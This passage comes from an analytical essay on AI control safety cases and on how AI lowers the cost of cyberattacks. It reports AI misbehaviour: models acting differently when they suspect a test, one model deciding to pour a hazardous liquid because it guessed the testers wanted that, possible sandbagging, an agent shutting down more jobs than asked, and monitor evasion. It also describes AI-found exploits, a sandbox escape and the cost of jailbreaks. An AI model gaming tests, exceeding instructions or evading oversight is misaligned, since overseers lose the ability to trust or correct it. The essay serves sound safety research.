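DeepMind expected the argument to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but did not link this period to anything measurable. Suppose that a model can do 30% of what a dangerous task requires. If that share doubles every four months, developers have about seven months before a successor can do all of it. If it doubles every two months, they have about three and a half, and the argument stops holding before the four months are over. The reviewers pointed out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on, because planning and an understanding of other minds make a model more useful.

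### Stealth and the people watching

On first reading, the reviewers had a doubt because DeepMind called its case an inability argument but discussed human oversight at length. This doubt turned out to be more important than they suggested at the time. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues went further and wrote that the inability case could be seen as "in fact a control case".

An AI needs stealth only if somebody is watching. DeepMind's first branch therefore assumes that Google's oversight works, and that it works about as well against an AI as against employees. DeepMind stated this comparison, but the word "inability" suggests a conclusion that would hold anywhere.

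Barrett and colleagues saw the difference this makes when they tried to reuse the case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wanted Gemini 2.5 to help write software for its robots. RobotCorp would use the model without Google's oversight. Its robots worked alongside people in factories and laboratories, and the company would not accept losses above $10 million, let alone $1 billion.

They withdrew the assumption about oversight because it contained nothing measurable. Like the claims Herley criticised, it could not be proved false, so it gave the argument no support. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks would catch a stated share of deliberately planted faults, with few enough false alarms for programmers to tolerate. They also relied on physical limits in the robots that apply regardless of who wrote the code. They had no evidence yet that the checks would meet the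 target, so they changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to keep funding the work.

### Where the bound runs out

A bound on what today's model can do is little help with a far more capable one, and supporters of AI control agree. In the discussion of John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), they repeated their view that control alone could not keep a "wildly superintelligent" AI safe, because the people and weaker AIs watching a model must not be too much less capable than it is. Shlegeris thinks control methods would probably still reduce the risk from a "moderately superintelligent" AI.

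They reply that control is for the period before then. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on a model's inability to do harm, then on control, and then on evidence that the model behaves well even though it could do harm. Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably soon stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness in a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

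Developers also have to recognise when control is about to stop working, but a model that has become good at hiding its abilities may look safer than its predecessor. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at small, regular steps in general capability. If performance on dangerous tasks has been rising steadily and then suddenly drops, developers should investigate the drop before treating it as good news. This would help if abilities grow smoothly, but some appear to emerge abruptly.

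### Tests that models recognise

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that someone was testing it.

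It is less clear whether this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's thoughts about being tested. Doing so changed how often the model acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most small effects on the answers in another, which used open-weight models.

In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely on hazardous tasks in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in a fifth of all episodes and never in real use, the measured rate would be 36% and the true rate 39%. That error is small, and suspicion may not have caused the gap between 24% and 39%, since the model could be more suspicious of obviously dangerous tasks. In one episode the model noticed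 the test, reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave better in a test than in real use because it thinks people are judging it, or worse because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens control arguments less than it weakens arguments about the model's good character. A test of character is worthless if the model behaves well only when it notices the test. In a test of ability, evaluators ask the model to do its best at something dangerous, so recognising the test matters only if the model then deliberately underperforms. Developers can't yet rule out this behaviour, known as sandbagging, so the objection still weakens the second premise.

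Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that tests before release cannot be the main basis for control, and developers should rely more on staged release and watching the model in use. Developers should also be careful with reassuring test results. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak evidence that current models could escape human control, but attributed this to immature tests rather than low risk.

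### Careless agents

Google DeepMind has looked for misbehaviour in a million tasks by its coding agents. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events its monitoring system flagged came from agents that had misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to finish, not from hostile intent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili give a similar example from Anthropic, in which an early version of Mythos shut down several jobs when it was asked to stop only one. If most misbehaviour is like this, a company that prepares for a cunning, hostile AI may be spending its money on the wrong problem.

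Many defences don't depend on the agent's motive. An agent without permission to delete a customer database can't delete it, whether by mistake or out of malice. The monitoring system's figures are weak evidence that hostile agents are rare, because such a system is most likely to miss agents that are trying to avoid it.

But some of the effort is needed only if the AI is hostile. A careless agent doesn't conceal its mistakes, so a simple check may catch them with much less effort. Assuming a hostile AI can also draw attention away from people. When Barrett and colleagues compared their RobotCorp case with the British guidance on insiders, they noticed that they had not considered an AI that influences employees or helps a dishonest one. They had left deliberate misuse to a separate safety case, and a threat that is partly human and partly AI could be left out of both.

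### Harmless AI and bad research

Wentworth argues that control, even if it works, addresses a small part of the danger. In his simplified model, early AI systems of roughly human ability can speed up research, and superintelligence comes later. Control is meant to let people safely use the early systems to work out how to align the later ones. Wentworth thinks that most of the risk comes from the later systems, and that the early ones will fail at this task without any scheming.

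In the story he considers most typical, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely check the answer by building a superintelligence and seeing what happens. The researchers believe they have solved the problem, the company goes ahead, and they discover the mistake too late. Every premise of the control argument could be true in this story, in which the early AI never causes any of the harms on the red team's list.

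Shlegeris replied that these limits were reasonable but did not justify giving control less than, say, 20% of all AI safety research effort. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to prevent a scheming AI from escaping or sabotaging research. He added that getting useful research out of a scheming AI is part of control, though researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was simpler.

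One commenter put invented numbers into Wentworth's model, with a 10% chance of disaster in the first stage and a 99% chance in the second. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the chance of survival rises to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the second risk to 98%, it rises to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth billions, but on these numbers alignment spending adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control spending does.

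The comparison changes if control also improves the research. If control halved the first risk and improved the AI's alignment work enough to cut the second risk to 98%, the chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%, slightly better than spending the money on alignment directly. Wentworth's objection is therefore stronger the more bad research comes from honest error, which control does little to correct, rather than from sabotage. About eight months after the exchange, he wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but never debated it. He expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

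## What happens when AI makes attacks cheaper

Any cost-to-attack argument contains an estimate of c, the attacker's cost. For attacks on software, c has mostly been the cost of paying skilled people for weeks or months. AI models now do much of that work, so an estimate from a year ago may be far too high.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described their test of Claude Mythos Preview. They put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail and ran it to check, then reported either a flaw or that it had found none. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. Another copy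 then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious had been in the code for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash an OpenBSD machine over the network.

The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Suppose each run costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. A single run will almost certainly fail, and repeating runs until one succeeds will cost $20,000 on average. The $20,000 figure is a better estimate of c, though a rough one, because one success in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true success rate several times higher or lower.

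An attacker who can use any of the flaws pays less. If there were 40 of them, each cost about $500. But a thief who wants to read the files on a machine can't use a flaw that only crashes it, so the price depends on what the attacker needs.

The attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, did this with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also gave it a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One of the more complicated attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each flaw, and organisations that install fixes a month late have been relying on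 that delay.

### How hard is a hard barrier?

Mythos Preview did worse when it attacked Linux over the network. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux's several layers of defence limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. But when it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

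These results are part of the evidence for Carlini and colleagues' claim that friction is losing its value while hard barriers remain important. The first half of the claim is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a defence forces an attacker to do 100 hours of tedious work. If an expert charges $150 an hour, the defence adds $15,000 to c. If a model can do the same work for $150, the defence adds only $150. A correctly written parameterized query is a hard barrier, so cheaper labour doesn't weaken it.

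The failed attacks on Linux are weaker evidence for the second half, because they could mean either that nothing could have got past those layers or that Mythos Preview wasn't good enough to find a way. Later results make the second explanation more plausible for at least some barriers. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox, which is supposed to keep a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. In a separate test, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. In both cases, the model got past defences that engineers had designed to stop an attacker, not just to slow one down, but neither result shows that anyone can now attack Linux from outside.

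A sandbox is a hard barrier only if its own code has no exploitable flaws, and these models have become good at finding such flaws. A sandbox that a weaker model never escapes may still have flaws that the model couldn't find or exploit, so a record of failed attacks is a poor reason to call something a hard barrier. Better reasons are a proof, a physical limit, such as a cable that can carry data in only one direction, or a design small enough for people to check completely.

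### From $42,000 to $168

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI allowed the model 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

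Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) puts the price at $12,500 per attempt. With a 30% success rate, an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average, so each success costs about $42,000, or over $2,000 for every hour of human work it replaces. For this particular task, an attacker would probably have spent less by hiring somebody.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. That would halve the cost of a success if an attempt still cost $12,500. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

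AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no route that its designers had planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The prices come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

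| Network and date of report | Model | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | about $42,000 |
| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | about $21,000 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

At face value, the cost of a successful attack fell 250-fold in under eight months, even though the later target was harder. Part of this fall is probably an artefact of how Breunig calculated the April cost. His figure comes to $125 per million tokens, compared with about $2.30 for the December figure. Most of the tokens in a long attack are text the model rereads. AI companies charge much less for this than for text the model writes, but Breunig seems to have charged every token at a single high rate. The April cost may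 therefore have been far below $42,000. For comparison, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or roughly fivefold over eight months.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. This is another best case, but it is less misleading than the $50 run on OpenBSD because all twelve runs succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and even at that rate a break-in would cost only around $215.

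Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a real company in other ways. It had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an alarm, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But AISI gave the models only a goal and no human help, and a skilled person working with a model might do better.

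### What a cheap attack does to the argument

The $168 also leaves out the cost of bypassing the model's safeguards, because AISI tested it with them off. An outsider would have to find a jailbreak first. Suppose this costs $14,000, roughly the least that FAR.AI thought a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would cost. Breaking into one network then costs $14,168. But an attacker who can use the same jailbreak on 100 networks pays an average of only $308 for each. The safeguards protect later victims much less than the first, because the attacker has already paid for the jailbreak.

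Cheaper attacks put smaller victims at risk. If failure costs the attacker only the price of the attempt, c, an attack breaks even when the gain V equals c/p, where p is the probability of success. This threshold falls from $42,000 on the April figures to $168 on the December figures, ignoring the jailbreak. A dental practice with $5,000 to steal would therefore go from unprofitable to profitable to attack, even if nothing about the practice had changed.

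The argument can still work if failure is expensive. Suppose a watchful defender cuts the chance of success to 90%, and a failed attack costs the attacker $100,000 in fines or prison time. The attack now breaks even at ($168 + $10,000)/0.9, or about $11,300, nearly all of it from the risk of punishment, so the dental practice is no longer worth attacking. When c is close to zero, deterrence depends on detecting attackers and being able to punish them, and it fails against someone in a country that will not prosecute. AISI's tests did not measure how often a security team would catch the model.

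Estimates of c should therefore include the date they were made. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Attack-potential scores from that time presumably are too.

### Budget or ability

If attacks keep getting cheaper, defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their own systems first. People disagree about how much defenders would have to spend.

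Breunig thinks defenders have to outspend attackers. He noticed that on The Last Ones, every model with a budget of 100 million tokens was still making progress when the tokens ran out. If spending more always turns up more flaws, a system is secure only when its owner has spent more on searching than any attacker will. He compares this to proof of work, the contest behind Bitcoin, in which computers guess numbers until one passes a test and whoever can afford the most guesses usually wins. Widely used free software may therefore become safer than a company's own code, because many companies can share the cost of searching it. But attackers will also spend more on searching it, because a flaw there is worth more.

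Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, answered that proof of work is the wrong comparison. A computer that keeps guessing numbers will eventually find one that passes, but a model that keeps examining a program will eventually have tried every line of thought it is capable of, and further runs add nothing. His example is the OpenBSD flaw, which consists of several oversights that do harm only in combination. When he tried weaker models on it, they sometimes pointed at a suspicious piece of code without working out how the oversights combined. He found that somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, since they made fewer wild guesses and still could not find the real problem.

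If each run has an independent chance p of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula shows where cost-to-attack and worst-case reasoning differ.

Breunig's claim is about n, the number of runs a budget will buy, and assumes that enough runs will find any flaw because p, the chance that a single run finds it, is small but above zero. Sanfilippo focuses on p, which depends on the model's ability. If the model cannot understand a flaw, p is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of runs.

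An experiment can separate the two by giving different models the same budget. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Each model had 300 turns per attempt. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part of the browser with 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with any of them, except that one succeeded with two when it ran inside its developer's own software. In a second experiment with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

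These results fit Sanfilippo's view better, but they don't prove that p was ever zero. Each model had six attempts at each of the 41 flaws, or 246 attempts. A model that fails 246 times might still have a 1% chance per attempt, and a rich attacker could make up for that with a few hundred more attempts. For example, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in the Firefox test, so a patient attacker could have used it instead of Mythos Preview by paying for about 90 times as many attempts.

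Zero Energy is stronger evidence for a ceiling, because GPT-5.6 Sol never got in and its successors always did, at a median cost of a few hundred dollars. But AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens. The newer models also have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

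Budget clearly matters for flaws that a given model is able to find. Mythos Preview found the most serious OpenBSD flaw only once in 1,000 runs, and at that rate 100 runs would have had about a 10% chance of finding it. Between models, ability has mattered more than any budget that testers have tried. A company that spends $1 million on searches with last year's model can therefore lose to an attacker who spends $200 with this year's. Breunig's rule works as long as both sides have equally good models. Sanfilippo concludes that whoever gets better models sooner will win, so it matters who receives a new model first. For this reason, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected software makers before anyone else. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within six to twelve months.

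### Running out of flaws

Both sides of that dispute allow that a defender might search forever. The AI researcher Richard Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, argues that the search can end. He assumes that a system has a large but finite number of flaws, N, and that finding and closing one costs about as much as finding and exploiting one. Call this cost k, to keep it apart from the cost of a whole attack. A defender with a budget of B can then close

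**B/k**

flaws. As AI makes k smaller, B/k grows until it reaches N, and then there is nothing left to attack. Cheap intelligence would thus remove the attacker's traditional advantage of needing only one flaw.

Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, all equally hard to find. The defender has $1 million to search for them, and the attacker has $10,000. The defender searches first, and each side finds flaws at random.

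| Cost per flaw | Defender closes | Attacker finds | Chance that at least one is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| $200 | 5,000 | 50 | over 99.9% |
| $110 | 9,090 | 90 | over 99.9% |
| $101 | 9,900 | 99 | 63% |
| $100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0% |

Socher's conclusion holds in the last row, where a defender who had no hope of keeping the attacker out at $1,000 per flaw is completely safe. But almost all of the benefit comes at the end, and someone who saw only the first three rows would conclude that AI does nothing for defence. When the cost falls from $1,000 to $110, the defender closes nine times as many flaws, but the attacker still gets in because the attacker's search has become cheaper too.

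The last row also depends on the program not changing. If programmers add new code every week, they add new flaws with it, and the defender has to find these before an attacker does. Socher says his argument fails if there are infinitely many ways to attack, or if attackers' costs fall sharply and defenders' do not.

The NCSC thinks costs are falling unequally. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), NCSC official Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked, while a defender has to get money to replace an old server or permission to interrupt a service for repairs. Heaton writes in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (2026) that buying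 an AI product does not get a change approved.

In Socher's model, this means splitting k into the cost of finding a flaw, which AI pushes towards zero, and the cost of installing the repair, which AI may hardly change. If each repair costs $500 in meetings, testing and interrupted work, a defender with $1 million can close at most 2,000 of the 10,000 flaws, even if finding them is free. The attacker pays only to find them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, software makers had fully repaired less than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

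Repairs have since sped up considerably. By November, the Linux developers had repaired over a thousand flaws in a single month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders don't always need the newest model. When AISI tried several models on a copy of its own systems, every one found something worth repairing.

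Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen this rise since September, mainly from attackers who combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models. None of the weaknesses they used was new. This supports Chismon more than Socher, because a defender who has known about a flaw for years does not need a better way of finding it. It also bears out the prediction that friction would weaken first, since these attackers had gained speed and persistence but no new abilities.

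### The best known attack

Token and chip prices fall gradually, and a defender can track them. The estimated cost of an attack can also collapse suddenly if somebody finds a better method.

Many new ciphers rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy with a convenient description of the grid and seems very hard without one, so that description can serve as a secret key. Cryptographers turned to lattices because they expect lattice ciphers to resist quantum computers, which could break older ciphers. Nobody has proved that the search is hard without the description, so cryptographers estimate the computation needed to break such a cipher from the best published method.

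A hypothetical example shows how much a better method can reduce the work an attack takes. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the key, and someone then finds an attack that takes n to the power log₂ n steps.

| Size of key, n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰ steps |
| 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2¹²¹ steps |

The new attack takes much less work than the old one, and lengthening the key adds less protection against it. Doubling the key's length multiplies the work of the old attack by 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, but multiplies the work of the new one by only about two million.

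In this example, an idea lowers the cost of the attack at the same moment for everyone who learns of it, and nobody's budget changes. The cost of finding a DES key, by contrast, fell because chips became cheaper, and anyone could follow the price of chips.

Designers usually choose a cipher's key size by estimating how much computation the best known attack would need and adding a margin. That estimate is an upper limit on the computation needed to break the cipher, since an attacker can always use the known method. Designers need a lower limit, and the two are close only if nobody is about to find a better attack. That was a fairly safe assumption when a few hundred specialists were looking for attacks and making slow progress.

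AI models may make well-studied ciphers less safe by finding better attacks on them. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research" on Zero Energy. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Mythos Preview had already found weaknesses in widely used cryptography software, although Carlini and colleagues trace these to programming mistakes, not to the ciphers themselves. Neither result shows how often such models will find a better attack on a well-studied cipher.

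The rate matters a great deal, though. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a discovery that ruins the estimate. A file that must stay secret for 20 years then has an 82% chance of doing so. If AI raises the yearly chance of such a discovery to 10%, the file's chance of staying secret falls to 12%.

"Known" also has to mean known to the defender. An intelligence agency that finds a better attack may keep it secret, and anyone who calculates c from published attacks will then overestimate it.

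Faster discovery can also help the defender. A cipher that survives years of searching by capable models will have stronger evidence of its security than any cipher has today. Until then, the weak premise matters most where a secret has to last. A company that can replace its signature method within a year needs its estimate to hold for only that year, and the probability of that would be 90% even at the higher rate of discovery.
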